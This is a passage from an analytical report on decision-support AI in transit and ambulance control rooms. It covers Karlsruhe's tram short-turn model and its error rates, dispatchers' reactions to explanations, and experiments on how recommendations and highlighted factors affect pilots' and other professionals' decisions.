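Working out the crew limits behind such a choice is mostly arithmetic. At the time of Carrel's visit, London Underground drivers could drive for at most eight and a half hours a day, and four and a quarter hours without a break. From the depot at White City, a round trip to Epping took 2 hours 12 minutes and one to West Ruislip took 57 minutes. A spare driver with 90 minutes of driving time left could cover the West Ruislip trip but not the Epping one. Dispatchers had to work this out from printed crew sheets that nobody updated during the day. Their computer showed how late each train was, but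 after a swap like the one above, a train could appear on time while its driver was late. Carrel suggested that an electronic display of crew locations might be worth the money. It would work only if staff entered every change of driver.

Drivers who exceeded the legal time limits were in theory entitled to park the train and stop work. Several dispatchers said that in a bad disruption drivers generally put up with the extra time, as long as they could assume that the control room was trying to keep it short. Software could easily store the legal limits, but it could hardly record how much goodwill drivers have left at the end of a difficult week.

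Staff's abilities are harder to record than their hours. The Welsh clinicians adapt their questions and advice to what they know about the skills and equipment of the ambulance crew at the scene. Wilson and colleagues report that official records of crews' resources often differ from what the crews have. An operator could, with some effort, keep a list of qualifications up to date, but staff would have good reason to object to a file on which drivers lose their nerve in an accident.

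### How far to trust a caller

Drivers who can't see the whole scene, or can't cope with it, may give the dispatcher inconsistent information. Bachmann and colleagues add that a driver shaken by an accident sometimes sends the wrong call signal, or a less urgent one because the accident doesn't seem serious enough. Some operators also hire drivers who speak little of the local language. How much a dispatcher should trust a radio report can therefore depend on which driver makes it.

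Dispatchers also judge whether a driver will carry out an instruction correctly. Several on the Central line avoided timetable changes that, in their experience, drivers might misunderstand or ignore. One preferred short-turning a late train to putting a spare driver on it, because every unplanned change of driver requires radio instructions and risks delay. An optimiser that assumes drivers will follow every instruction correctly would undervalue this simpler plan.

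The Welsh clinicians listen to more than the caller's words. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask whether the baby is the patient, since a baby who can cry is getting some air. After a collision between a van and a cyclist, they may ask how far away the cyclist ended up or whether the van is dented.

The control room records these calls, but nobody has time to play them back while deciding. It would be easier to store the source and time of each report, so that software could treat a paramedic's account differently from a passer-by's. The Welsh staff wanted something similar, and would consider a suggestion to dispatch a team only if the software could show its evidence, including whether a statement came from the patient, a bystander or a paramedic. An operator could go further and compare each driver's reports with what wardens later found, but the comparison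 would need many incidents per driver to be informative.

### What colleagues are about to do

Sociologists had studied the control rooms of the London Underground almost two decades before Carrel's visit. *Control Rooms*, a university handbook, describes two of the roles there, a controller who manages the train schedule and an announcer who tells waiting passengers when to expect the next train. According to AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of a 1991 paper by Christian Heath and Paul Luff, the two overhear each other's calls, infer what is happening and make their own calls accordingly. They do this while carrying on with their own tasks and without talking to each other directly. The dispatchers who inform passengers in the German and Singaporean control rooms also get much of their information by listening to their colleagues.

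Wilson and colleagues measured this kind of cooperation. At the Welsh desk, the researcher recorded an exchange about every two minutes on average, including calls to people outside the team. The most common kind was an update between the two colleagues on the overall situation, such as which team would soon be free. In the busiest hour of one shift, they gave 20 of 22 such updates without being asked. In the busiest hour of another shift, with one of the same two people working, only four of 18 were given without being asked. How much a dispatcher knows can therefore depend on which colleague they work with.

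What dispatchers know also depends on where they sit. On some shifts, two colleagues worked from different places and often muted their shared line during outside calls. They then had to tell each other about conversations they would have overheard in the same room. They also could not use hand signals or point at a screen.

Control systems can log what a colleague has already done, but somebody would have to type in what the colleague intends to do before it happens, when there is least time for typing. Speech recognition could pick up some intentions that staff say aloud, but it would miss glances and pointing, and it would mean recording staff throughout their shifts. *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992) discusses the suggestion that some technologies have failed because they did not fit ordinary working practice. A recommendation that appears silently on one dispatcher's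 screen could have this problem, because the person at the next desk can't overhear it.

### Where software could help the ambulance desk

In the Welsh study, Wilson and colleagues looked for where in the work an algorithm might help. They divide the path from an emergency call to a specialist team into three decisions. At each successive decision, staff have more information about fewer calls.

| Decision | Main information about the call | Share of calls that get this far |
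|---|---|---|
| Whether to open the call | One line in a list: a code, a place, an approximate age and a short note | All |
| Whether to seek information from the scene | The call-taker's full notes | Over half |
| Whether to send a team | Live conversation, sometimes video | Under 2% |

They conclude that software could best help with the decision to open a call. The list may contain 100 calls at a quiet time and 250 at a busy one, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Staff constantly look away from it and then have to find their place again. The information is limited, but it is already in one system, and a simple score next to each call would hardly disturb anyone. Clinicians could also correct a sample of the scores on every shift, whereas doing the same for the other two decisions would take far too long.

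The list's lack of detail is still a serious weakness. Someone who has fallen and then been crushed by a heavy object may be listed only as a fall if the caller mentions the fall first. A score based on that entry would reflect the same mistake.

Before sending a team, staff also need to know which teams will soon be free, which hospital is short of space and which team started the day with an equipment problem. They keep these facts in their heads or on paper. Wilson and colleagues judge that entering every change into a computer would be far too much work and would distract staff from clinical decisions.

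Staff also doubted that the software could interpret background sounds or ask the right question at the right time, and they expected its explanations to be long-winded. The study did not test these beliefs, and a good conversational system might prove some of them wrong. But even a perfect system could not use a hospital's remaining capacity if that figure was only on paper. The clinicians' own preference also strongly influenced the choice of the opening decision. That preference affects whether they would use the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool would help patients most there.

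An earlier attempt to record expert judgement at this desk failed because it relied on call-takers who lacked the necessary knowledge. The ambulance service let them flag calls that might need a specialist team, but they had difficulty recognising such cases. They flagged many calls that didn't need a team and missed many that did. Checking the flags became an extra task for the two people at the desk, and the service eventually removed the function.

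### Whether the knowledge improves decisions

In the tram example, the value of overrides depends on how often dispatchers override on event days and how often they do so needlessly on ordinary days. The observation studies report neither figure. They show that dispatchers use local knowledge, but not whether this helped passengers or how often the knowledge was wrong. Briem and colleagues consider five interviews too few to base formal rules on.

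In one case on the Central line, a damaged train that could go no faster than 15 km/h was standing on a reversing track at North Acton. No scheduled train needed that track because a special timetable was in force. The dispatchers nevertheless sent the train to the depot at once, delaying several others, because they wanted to keep the track free in case of another disruption. This may have been wise, but nobody can tell without knowing how often a second disruption occurs in time for the empty track to be useful.

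Some evidence suggests that experience can mislead dispatchers. The Central line's computer system did not display headways, and the large overview screens were not to scale, so dispatchers often noticed uneven service only once it was obvious. They also moved trains from the busy central section to fill gaps on the branches. Carrel concludes that some of their rules of thumb may not have been best for passengers.

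Better evidence requires data on what happened after dispatchers intervened. Carrel and colleagues later combined records of train movements with passengers' travel times from station entrance to exit. Their analysis found weaknesses in the dispatchers' response in one London case and supported the dispatchers' strategy in another. This method can test an intervention, but testing the knowledge behind it would also require the dispatcher to record the reason at the time.

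Outcomes are harder to interpret at the ambulance desk. The records show whether a specialist team treated the patient, but a patient who dies before the team can start counts as untreated, even if sending the team was right. Patients who needed a team but never got one hardly appear in the routine data. Wilson and colleagues therefore regard the clinicians' feedback as the closest available substitute for a correct answer, although it cannot reveal mistakes that the clinicians share.

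## A case report on the tram short-turn assistant in Karlsruhe

Developers trained a model to reproduce the past decisions of dispatchers in Karlsruhe's tram control room, treating those decisions as the correct answers. The work was part of KARL, a publicly funded project in which 17 partners from research and industry studied artificial intelligence in the workplace. INIT worked on the tram assistant with partners including Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences and Lavrio Solutions, a small data science company.

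Kopp, Weitemeyer and colleagues (2023) describe the model and its problems in *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Entscheidungsunterstützung in Leitstellen des Personennahverkehrs*. They draw on interviews, workshops and conversations with dispatchers and managers at several operators, and on their own experience of building the model. Their admission that it was not ready for practical use is easy to believe, because three of the five authors worked for INIT or Lavrio, and both companies would have gained more from a success.

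### Two and a half years of trips

The team began with short turns because they are fairly common, and because both the short turns and the delays that usually prompt them are easy to find in the records.

The training data covered two and a half years. Each row described one trip at one stop, with a label for whether a dispatcher had ordered a short turn. The features were the date and time, the stop, the line and trip numbers, the tram's delay and the gap to the next trip on the same line. The team later added the number of stops already served and the distance from the start of the line. Dispatchers had said that they consider how much farther passengers might want to travel, so the developers calculated the distance to the end of the line.

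The training data was limited to lines and stops where short turns had happened before, which still left more than ten million rows. The restriction is sensible, since trams can't turn just anywhere, but it means the model has no examples from places where dispatchers have never short-turned a tram.

The data included no radio calls. The operator doesn't record them, and the developers had no access to the live control room, so they could not try speech recognition. Dispatchers type up some of what they hear, often long after the event, in a system separate from the one that tracks the trams. The developers also couldn't access systems that other suppliers had built.

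The data also lacked passenger loads and traffic conditions. Kopp and colleagues planned to add both. However, they would calculate traffic conditions from the time of day, so the data would reflect an ordinary rush hour but not the extra traffic from a concert.

### The choice of LightGBM

The developers tried seven learning algorithms and chose LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They had to train the other six on only part of the ordinary trips, because most of them could not handle so many rows or so few short turns among them. LightGBM could use all the data and trained quickly, whereas neural networks sometimes took more than 100 times as long. The team then tested every algorithm on data with the real proportion of short turns. These are the results for five of them:

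| Algorithm | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| TabNet (a neural network) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's output matched the dispatcher's decision. Precision is the share of recommended short turns that a dispatcher had ordered, and recall is the share of ordered short turns that the model recommended. LightGBM identified almost half of the ordered short turns, but only about three in every 100 of its recommendations matched one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, identified 73% of the ordered short turns but made an even larger number of wrong recommendations.

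ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. A value of 0.90 means that the model scores a randomly chosen case with a short turn above a randomly chosen case without one 90% of the time. A model with this value may still be of little use because short turns are so rare. In one of the team's tests, there were more than 11,000 ordinary cases for every short turn. If a tenth of them score higher than the short turn, over 1,100 ordinary cases rank ahead of it.

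LightGBM was the best choice mainly because it ranked cases better and was practical to work with. The paper calls the results of all seven algorithms unsatisfactory.

### Errors for each correct suggestion

Transport staff found measures such as ROC-AUC hard to follow, so the developers also counted how many errors the model made for every short turn it got right. They published the counts for two configurations, here called the sensitive model, which recommends many short turns, and the strict model, which recommends very few. The last three rows of the table follow from those counts.

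| For each correct suggestion | Sensitive model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | over 50 | 0.4 |
| Missed short turns | 2.5 | over 30 |
| Ordinary cases correctly left alone | over 40,000 | over 100,000 |
| Share of suggestions that are correct | under 2% | about 71% |
| Share of short turns found | about 29% | about 3% |
| Errors if the software never recommended a short turn | 3.5 | over 31 |

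The sensitive model makes at least 52.5 errors for each correct suggestion. A rule that never recommends a short turn would miss all 3.5 real short turns but make no other errors. If the published minimum figures are taken at face value, the model is right in 99.87% of cases and the useless rule in 99.99%.

A model that recommends short turns is more accurate than the useless rule only if more than half of its recommendations are correct. The strict model barely passes this test, making 30.4 errors for every 31 short turns, while the useless rule makes 31. We can therefore learn almost nothing about either model from its accuracy.

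Neither set of counts comes from the LightGBM model in the earlier table. That model's precision of 0.03 and recall of 0.48 correspond to about 32 false alarms and 1.1 missed short turns for each correct suggestion, so the counts must come from another configuration. Describing a single model as finding 48% of the short turns and raising 50 false alarms for each would therefore be wrong.

Briem's Karlsruhe counts come to about seven shortened trips a day, which allows a rough estimate of how often each model would be right or wrong at work. At that rate, the sensitive model would make about two correct suggestions and more than 100 false ones a day. The strict model would rarely disturb anyone but would also be little help, making one correct suggestion roughly every four days and raising a false alarm every ten days or so.

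The real number of interruptions might be lower. The paper describes the cases as trips, but short turns are about 100 times rarer in the sensitive model's counts than in Briem's, so the cases are probably individual stops. A late tram could then cause a false alarm at several stops in a row, but a dispatcher would need to dismiss the suggestion only once. A nearly right suggestion, such as turning a tram one stop earlier than the dispatcher did, would count as both a false alarm and a missed short turn.

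Dispatchers couldn't say in general which kind of error they would rather accept, because the consequences depend on the situation. Kopp and colleagues argue that a wrong suggestion can be as bad for passengers as a missing one. That is true if the dispatcher follows it, but a dispatcher who rejects it loses only time and attention. A dispatcher who receives no suggestion decides as before, although missing suggestions would become more serious if dispatchers began to rely on the software to flag when a tram needed turning.

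When the developers discussed the results with transport experts, it soon became clear that a model with these errors would bring no practical benefit.

### Past decisions as a teacher

All these figures measure agreement with dispatchers. A false alarm is a suggestion that a dispatcher did not act on at the time, even if the suggestion was good.

Dispatchers sometimes have no time to order a short turn because a more serious incident needs their full attention. In the data, a tram that a dispatcher deliberately let run to the end of the line looks the same as one that nobody had time to deal with. Dispatchers order other short turns late for the same reason. The data then record the order at a later stop and with a longer delay, so the model learns to recommend short turns too late. Control rooms often review larger incidents afterwards, but their conclusions don't reach the training data.

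Some false alarms may therefore have been good suggestions, but this can't explain most of them. If dispatchers had time for only half of the worthwhile short turns, a perfect model would raise one false alarm for each correct suggestion. To explain more than 50 false alarms per correct suggestion, dispatchers would have to have missed more than 50 worthwhile short turns for every one they ordered, which is hard to believe. The team could have found out how many suggestions were sensible by running the model in the background and asking dispatchers to judge a sample at the end of each shift, while they still remembered the circumstances.

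Dispatchers also differ from one another and often have no common instructions. If one dispatcher would turn a certain tram and a colleague would let it run on, the model can only learn an average of the two, which may not match anyone's idea of good practice. Giving the model the name of the dispatcher on duty would improve its predictions, but the operator would then have to decide whose habits the software should recommend.

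The team also considered written if-then rules, which would avoid the distorted data. Somebody would first have to work out the rules in interviews, which would take a lot of work because dispatchers' practices differ. The advantage is that the operator would have to settle these disagreements openly, whereas a model trained on past decisions mixes the competing practices without anyone choosing between them.

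The lack of an agreed measure of good service is a problem here too. Passenger satisfaction usually comes first, and above all nobody should be left stranded at a stop. But Kopp and colleagues found no fixed rule for weighing, for example, a longer journey on a diverted tram against a cancelled trip. Reinforcement learning needs such a rule to define its reward. A classifier can be trained without one, but it then reproduces whatever priorities the dispatchers had.

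Finally, much of the data was out of date. Karlsruhe had spent years rebuilding its rail network and had repeatedly rerouted lines around the construction sites. Some stops and timetables no longer matched the records, and some of the rebuilt sections had new rules for handling disruptions. A model that is based on particular lines and stops can't use such data. The developers couldn't train the model again until they had new records from the finished network.

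Better records would help with only some of these problems. The new network will eventually produce up-to-date data, but even ten years of it would not show whether a dispatcher chose to let a tram run on or lacked the time to short-turn it.

### The close button and gut feeling

The dispatchers saw the assistant only as a mock-up. Natalie Beyer, a co-founder of Lavrio, described their reaction in *Driving Trust and Addressing Ethical Challenges in Transportation through Explainable AI*, a talk at the PyCon DE conference in April 2025. The developers were excited to present a screen that marked good opportunities for a short turn. The dispatchers said it was nice but asked where the close button was.

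One dispatcher said that the suggestion felt forced and that they did not like being told what to do. The planned design gave some grounds for this, because INIT intended to connect the assistant to the control system so that accepting a suggestion would trigger the measure automatically. This would save work, but a single click could then make more than 100 passengers leave a tram.

Beyer advises other developers to ask users as early as possible. The project had surveyed control-room staff at the start, but according to Beyer they raised the complaint only when they saw the draft. People may find it easier to object to something on a screen than to say in advance what would bother them. With the sensitive model, dispatchers who kept making the same decisions as before would also have used the close button on more than 50 of every 51 suggestions.

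Dispatchers had already raised deeper objections in the conversations for the 2023 paper. They insisted that good decisions require a certain gut feeling, and they had little confidence in the model because they did not think anyone could measure that feeling and build it in.

Some of what dispatchers call gut feeling probably consists of radio calls, crew hours and local knowledge that the model never received. Dispatchers who know what is missing have good reason to distrust its recommendations, whether or not they fear for their jobs. Kopp and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may be reluctant to share what they know because exclusive knowledge makes them hard to replace. This is possible, but the missing information is a simpler explanation.

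The dispatchers' fear of replacement isn't unreasonable either. INIT wants the assistant to help new employees and stand-ins with little experience. If this succeeded, the operator would depend less on its most experienced dispatchers, even if the software never made a decision alone. Still, INIT promises that dispatchers will stay in full control, and the software is unlikely to put them out of work soon because many of them are about to retire.

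The dispatchers the assistant is meant to help are also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion. Someone with 20 years in the job will mostly find such a suggestion a nuisance, but a stand-in who has never seen a certain stop after a football match is more likely to follow it.

### 120 passengers at Europaplatz

Europaplatz is a busy square in Karlsruhe, with cars and many pedestrians around the tram tracks. Beyer first used it to explain why short turns are useful. A tram is on its way there from the Mühlburger Tor stop when an accident blocks the line. If the tram waits, others will soon queue behind it, so the dispatcher tells the driver to turn around in a loop and go back.

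Later in the talk, Beyer used the same square to show what knowledge the software lacks. In this example, a tram has 120 or 130 people on board, which the model rates as a reasonable number for a short turn. But the dispatchers know that Europaplatz is very busy at that moment, and they will not order the short turn because it would add 120 people to those already waiting there.

The software and the dispatchers agree on the number of passengers, but only the dispatchers know how full the square is.

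The 2023 model would have done worse because it had no data on passenger load. Adding the load is an improvement, but the figure alone could mislead. The screen can now show 120 passengers among the factors behind the recommendation, and a hurried dispatcher might assume that the software has checked whether there is room for them.

The danger of the short turn depends on how many people it would add to the crowd and how long they would stay. At a large interchange, many of the 120 would have got off anyway, so only those who wanted to travel further would add to the crowd. Their wait depends on when the next tram arrives and how much room it has. The screen Beyer described shows when the next tram of the same line is due, but Beyer did not list its load among the items shown. If there is a real danger of a crush, however, a fairly modest suspicion justifies letting the tram run on, as in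 the invented event-day example.

Beyer gave the example in reply to an audience question, as an illustration and not a record of a particular evening. But it fits Carrel's observations about platform space on the Central line.

Data on crowds could solve this particular problem. Beyer said the assistant still received its data almost entirely from INIT's software, and that the team was working on ways to include data on demonstrations. This would help on evenings when a demonstration fills the square, but not when people are waiting there because another line has broken down.

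### Conflicting opinions about explanations

The developers used SHAP so that dispatchers could see the main factors behind every recommendation. In a published example, the model recommends a short turn mainly because the tram is late, and also because of its distance to the end of the line. Its distance from the start counts against the short turn. But on any one line, each distance determines the other, so the explanation presents the tram's position as a reason both for and against the short turn.

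The dispatchers in the 2023 conversations showed little interest in such explanations. They said they had no time to study detailed explanations while making a decision. Kopp and colleagues add that such an explanation implies that specific criteria and formulas could replace a dispatcher's experience, and that dispatchers may take this as a slight on their intuition.

The team drew a new mock-up after the reaction to the first one. According to Beyer, it shows the number of passengers, the delay, how often the line runs, how far along the route the tram is and when the next tram will come. It also shows whether a short turn is possible there and whether another tram has to wait for this one so that passengers can change. Dispatchers see some of the most important factors when they move the mouse over the suggestion, and can then open the full SHAP display. A line that runs only every half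 hour would appear in blue, as a factor against the short turn, because passengers might have to wait 25 minutes. The new version also has a close button.

For a bachelor's thesis, a student then asked 11 dispatchers what they thought of it. Everyone who answered the question agreed, at least to some degree, that they would have enough time to look at the explanations in a real situation. Most also agreed that the explanations helped them understand why the software had suggested a measure, though some were neutral.

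The most likely reason for the change is that the dispatchers were judging something different. In 2023 they talked about explanations in general and objected to detailed ones. The new mock-up has short labels that are readable at a glance, and opening the full display is optional. Dispatchers may well have time to read three highlighted numbers but not a page of reasons.

The questions also differed. Kopp and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would make dispatchers trust the software, whereas the survey questions were about whether dispatchers had time for the explanations and understood them. A dispatcher can understand why a model recommends a short turn and still think the recommendation is wrong.

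A third possibility is that the 11 wanted to be encouraging. They were answering a student's questionnaire about a screen that now had the button dispatchers had asked for, and it is easier to agree to some degree than to tell a student that the work is useless. It is unclear from the talk whether any of them had also taken part in the earlier conversations, so it is possible that nobody changed their mind.

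Even without these doubts, 11 people is a very small sample. If all of them answered the question about time and were chosen at random from a large workforce, up to 24% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

A mock-up survey can show whether dispatchers understand the labels and what they find missing from the screen, such as the requested close button. But people looking at a drawing in a quiet room can only guess what they would do with a driver on the radio and an ambulance on the way, so the answer about having enough time is also a guess. A trial could settle the question by recording how often dispatchers open the explanations during real incidents.

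The survey also could not show which part of the screen helped. The passenger load is useful to a dispatcher who knows that Europaplatz is crowded, even if the recommendation is wrong and no factors are highlighted. Beyer believed that dispatchers liked the highlighting most. Separating these effects would require comparing a group that sees only the numbers, a group that also sees a recommendation, and a group that sees the highlighted factors as well.

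Beyer acknowledged that the survey did not feel like scientific proof and turned to an experiment with factory inspectors for stronger evidence. Beyer also warned that dispatchers might accept suggestions without checking them, or might think the highlighted factors explained a short turn when the real reason was a radio call.

At the end, an audience member asked how reliable the explanations were. Beyer did not know how to check them and said that one could only check whether the prediction was right. But developers can test whether an explanation describes the model by changing a feature and running the model again. Testing whether it matches a dispatcher's reasons is much harder, because the records contain the decision but not the reasons for it.

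### What became of the assistant

KARL began on 1 April 2021 (Hochschule Karlsruhe, *Wie beeinflusst Künstliche Intelligenz das Arbeiten und Lernen in der Region?*, 2021). It was due to run until March 2026, according to Schmitting's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis* (2024), a closing report by the motoring club ADAC Nordbaden, which had worked on a travel advice tool and left the project early. No final evaluation of the tram assistant appears to be public.

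Some descriptions of the assistant go beyond the evidence. *Driving Trust and Fairness* (Beyer, 2025), an announcement for the PyCon talk, describes explainable AI as already part of Karlsruhe's tram system, where it supposedly shows staff whether weather, mechanical failures or traffic caused a delay, but the talk presented a mock-up. The features published in 2023 included neither weather nor mechanical failures, and SHAP could not have identified the cause of a delay even if they had.

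In the talk, Beyer said that LightGBM worked well enough because the aim was to support dispatchers, not to reach 100% accuracy. That would be a good answer for a model that was right most of the time, but in the 2023 results about 97 of every 100 suggestions did not match what a dispatcher had done. The model may have improved since then, but Beyer gave no new figures.

INIT's *Using AI to Support Staff and Improve Operational Efficiency in Public Transport*, an undated but later page, claims that KARL shows how AI can bring "tangible relief" to control rooms. It gives no error rates, mentions no trial, and describes the company's control-room tools as still in development. INIT's *Automation and AI in Public Transit*, written for American customers, likewise presents the assistant as research. Neither page reports that a dispatcher has used KARL to short-turn a tram.

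## Experiments on recommendations and highlighted factors

The Karlsruhe dispatchers judged a drawing of a screen, so their judgments cannot show how they would decide when using a working system. Experimenters in other fields have measured such decisions by giving some people advice or highlighted factors, giving others neither, and comparing the results. Of the participants in these experiments, airline pilots do the work most like a dispatcher's, because they also have to choose between options ranked by software that lacks some relevant information.

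### A closed airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots individually in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport in three situations where the flight could not continue to its destination. All worked for German airlines, 30 of them as first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours.

A tablet next to the simulator listed the surrounding airports in a table, with runway and weather data, flying time and the fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions. The first showed only the table. In the second, once an emergency began, the software ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and put yellow or red marks on values that barely met or failed its criteria. The third showed marks but no recommendations, and was also available during normal flight so that pilots could consider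 possible airports before an emergency. The fourth showed marks during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

The most revealing scenario involved a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilot learned that a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The software ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first, but it had no data on traffic. Every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

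Pilots did not need expertise in airport capacity to notice the problem. Four other pilots, who helped to plan the experiment, brought up the traffic in Hanover without being asked. Zhang and colleagues told every participant that the software ignored anything missing from the table. If a participant thought of the traffic, the researchers confirmed that Hanover was running out of space, so the pilots who chose Hanover were those who had not considered it.

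| What the tablet showed | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations and marks in an emergency | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Marks throughout, no recommendations | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Marks throughout, recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

If recommendations made no difference, a gap as large as six against one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions with the plain table, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons raises the 2% to about 6%, just above the conventional 5% limit. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the plain table. The groups are also too small to show that seeing the marks during normal flight protects pilots from bad recommendations, because a gap of six against three could easily arise by chance.

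The last column counts the pilots who thought of the missing fact, the traffic. Two pilots with the plain table avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, so they made a good choice without thinking of the traffic. By this count, pilots who had marks throughout and recommendations in the emergency did as well as those with the plain table. Of the eight who first saw the software's evaluation in the emergency, only two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out their own options.

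Haste does not explain the oversight, because the Hamburg closure was the least urgent of the three situations and the pilots took about the same time to decide with each version of the tablet.

In the other two situations, almost everyone chose the airport that the software favoured. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, and when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, 31 chose Casablanca. In each case, seven of the eight pilots with the plain table made the same choice. A high acceptance rate therefore does not indicate over-reliance unless researchers know what people would have done without the advice.

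After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table, but pilots with marks alone decided 99 seconds faster than the plain-table group. In the medical emergency, pilots who had recommendations and had also seen the marks beforehand were 82 seconds faster than those who had only the recommendations. Pilots who had seen the marks had often already settled on Casablanca and used the recommendation to confirm their choice, while the others had to check the recommendation first. The evidence for the 85-second and 82-second differences is weak, at the 10% level.

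### Red marks on wet runways

The marks influenced pilots even without a recommendation. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, which the software marked in red. Pilots who saw the plain table either said briefly that the wetness was not critical or did not mention it. Many of those who saw the red marks also considered the runways safe enough, but found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot who saw marks but no recommendations admitted to looking at Hanover because of the colour, and half of that group chose Hanover.

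The red marks were accurate, since the runways did fail the software's criterion. But the display showed a minor drawback of Berlin in red and omitted the serious drawback of Hanover. The display in the Europaplatz example would have the same flaw.

No group saw recommendations without highlights, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the recommendations and how much from the highlights. It does show that removing the recommendations and keeping the highlights would not necessarily eliminate the over-reliance.

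The pilots' comments suggest that they wanted the software to explain its figures more than its recommendations. Three wondered why it recommended a certain airport, while 17 asked exactly what its figures covered, for example whether the flying time included the approach. For 30 of the 32 pilots, the most valuable feature was having all the information in one place, which the plain table also gave them.

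### A photograph the model never saw

The pilots with the plain table had to think of the traffic themselves. People do better when they can see the information the model lacks. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* with 101 people who estimated the prices of 15 Californian houses. A model estimated the prices from each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants saw only this information, while the others also saw a photograph of each house. Everyone made an estimate, saw the model's estimate, and then adjusted it.

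| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participant after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the participants with photographs beat the model by a statistically significant amount, even though they did much worse than the model when working alone.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) later split this improvement into gains and losses. Where participants' own estimates were better, moving the final estimate towards them improved it by $14,468 per house without the photograph and $27,860 with it. Other changes made the estimates worse, by a net $11,483 without the photograph and $12,789 with it. The photograph nearly doubled the gains and increased the losses only slightly. In the invented tram example, this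 would mean more useful overrides without many more needless ones.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers stressed to all participants that the model had not seen any photographs, and every photograph was relevant to the price. Dispatchers, by contrast, hear a lot on the radio that is irrelevant to whether a tram should turn.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that contextual information the AI lacked improved professional radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. Private knowledge and a useful model are evidently not enough if people combine them badly.

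The theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives one possible reason. If a person and a model have mostly different information, the person gains from the model's advice even when treating all of it as new. If their information overlaps more, the person counts the shared information twice, which can do so much harm when the model is weak that it is better to withhold its advice.

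Hemmer's participants did better with the model than either did alone, which is not the usual result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped more when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and when the AI was better, human involvement often made the decisions worse.

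### Reminders of what the model lacks

If people overlook what a model doesn't know, reminding them may help. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested such reminders with 664 people, who also estimated house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model received only five. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish.

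One group received no reminder. Another learned at the start which three facts the model lacked. A third group learned this too and saw the three facts highlighted in yellow next to every house, with a suggestion to take them into account. Everyone practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each estimate, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

The constant reminders changed how people made their estimates. Experienced house hunters in the other two groups relied more on their own judgement, and one who had received only the initial reminder dismissed the model because it lacked information. Those with constant reminders tended to combine the model's estimate with the missing facts. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of the materials, the most informative of the missing facts.

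But the reminders did not make the estimates significantly more accurate. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's, by $17,466 without reminders, $15,560 with the initial reminder and $20,226 with constant reminders. Among less experienced participants, the initial reminder alone increased errors. Novices who know that the model lacks some information may change its output without knowing how much to change it.

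A reminder can also draw attention to a missing fact that doesn't matter. The type of heating added almost no information beyond what the model already used, and most of the practice houses had the same type. Less experienced participants who had received a reminder still tried to use it during practice, but stopped once they saw from the true prices that it didn't help.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that the constant reminders didn't clearly help because people didn't need them. Participants had only eight facts to consider and saw the true price after each practice house, so most worked out for themselves what the model was missing. Across all groups, 80% mentioned at least one of the three facts when they described their method.

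Dispatchers rarely get such clear feedback. If a tram runs on to the end of the line, nobody sees what would have happened had it turned back. Dispatchers might therefore benefit more from reminders than the participants did, but they would also take longer to notice that a reminder was misleading. A single warning at the start seems unlikely to be enough, since the pilots received one and most of those given recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

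The yellow highlighting was also more helpful than any cue a control-room screen could give about radio calls, because it showed the facts the AI was missing. A short-turn assistant could display a reminder that it has no crowd data, but dispatchers would still not know from the screen how crowded the platform was.

### Heat maps in a factory and a clinic

Some highlights clearly help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in images of electronic products. Each worker had at most 35 minutes to inspect 200 images, with a reference image of a faultless product. The AI gave every product a quality score. One group saw only this score, while the other also saw a heat map that coloured the places where the AI suspected a defect.

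The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases that people identified and the share of sound cases that they cleared.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct AI predictions they followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
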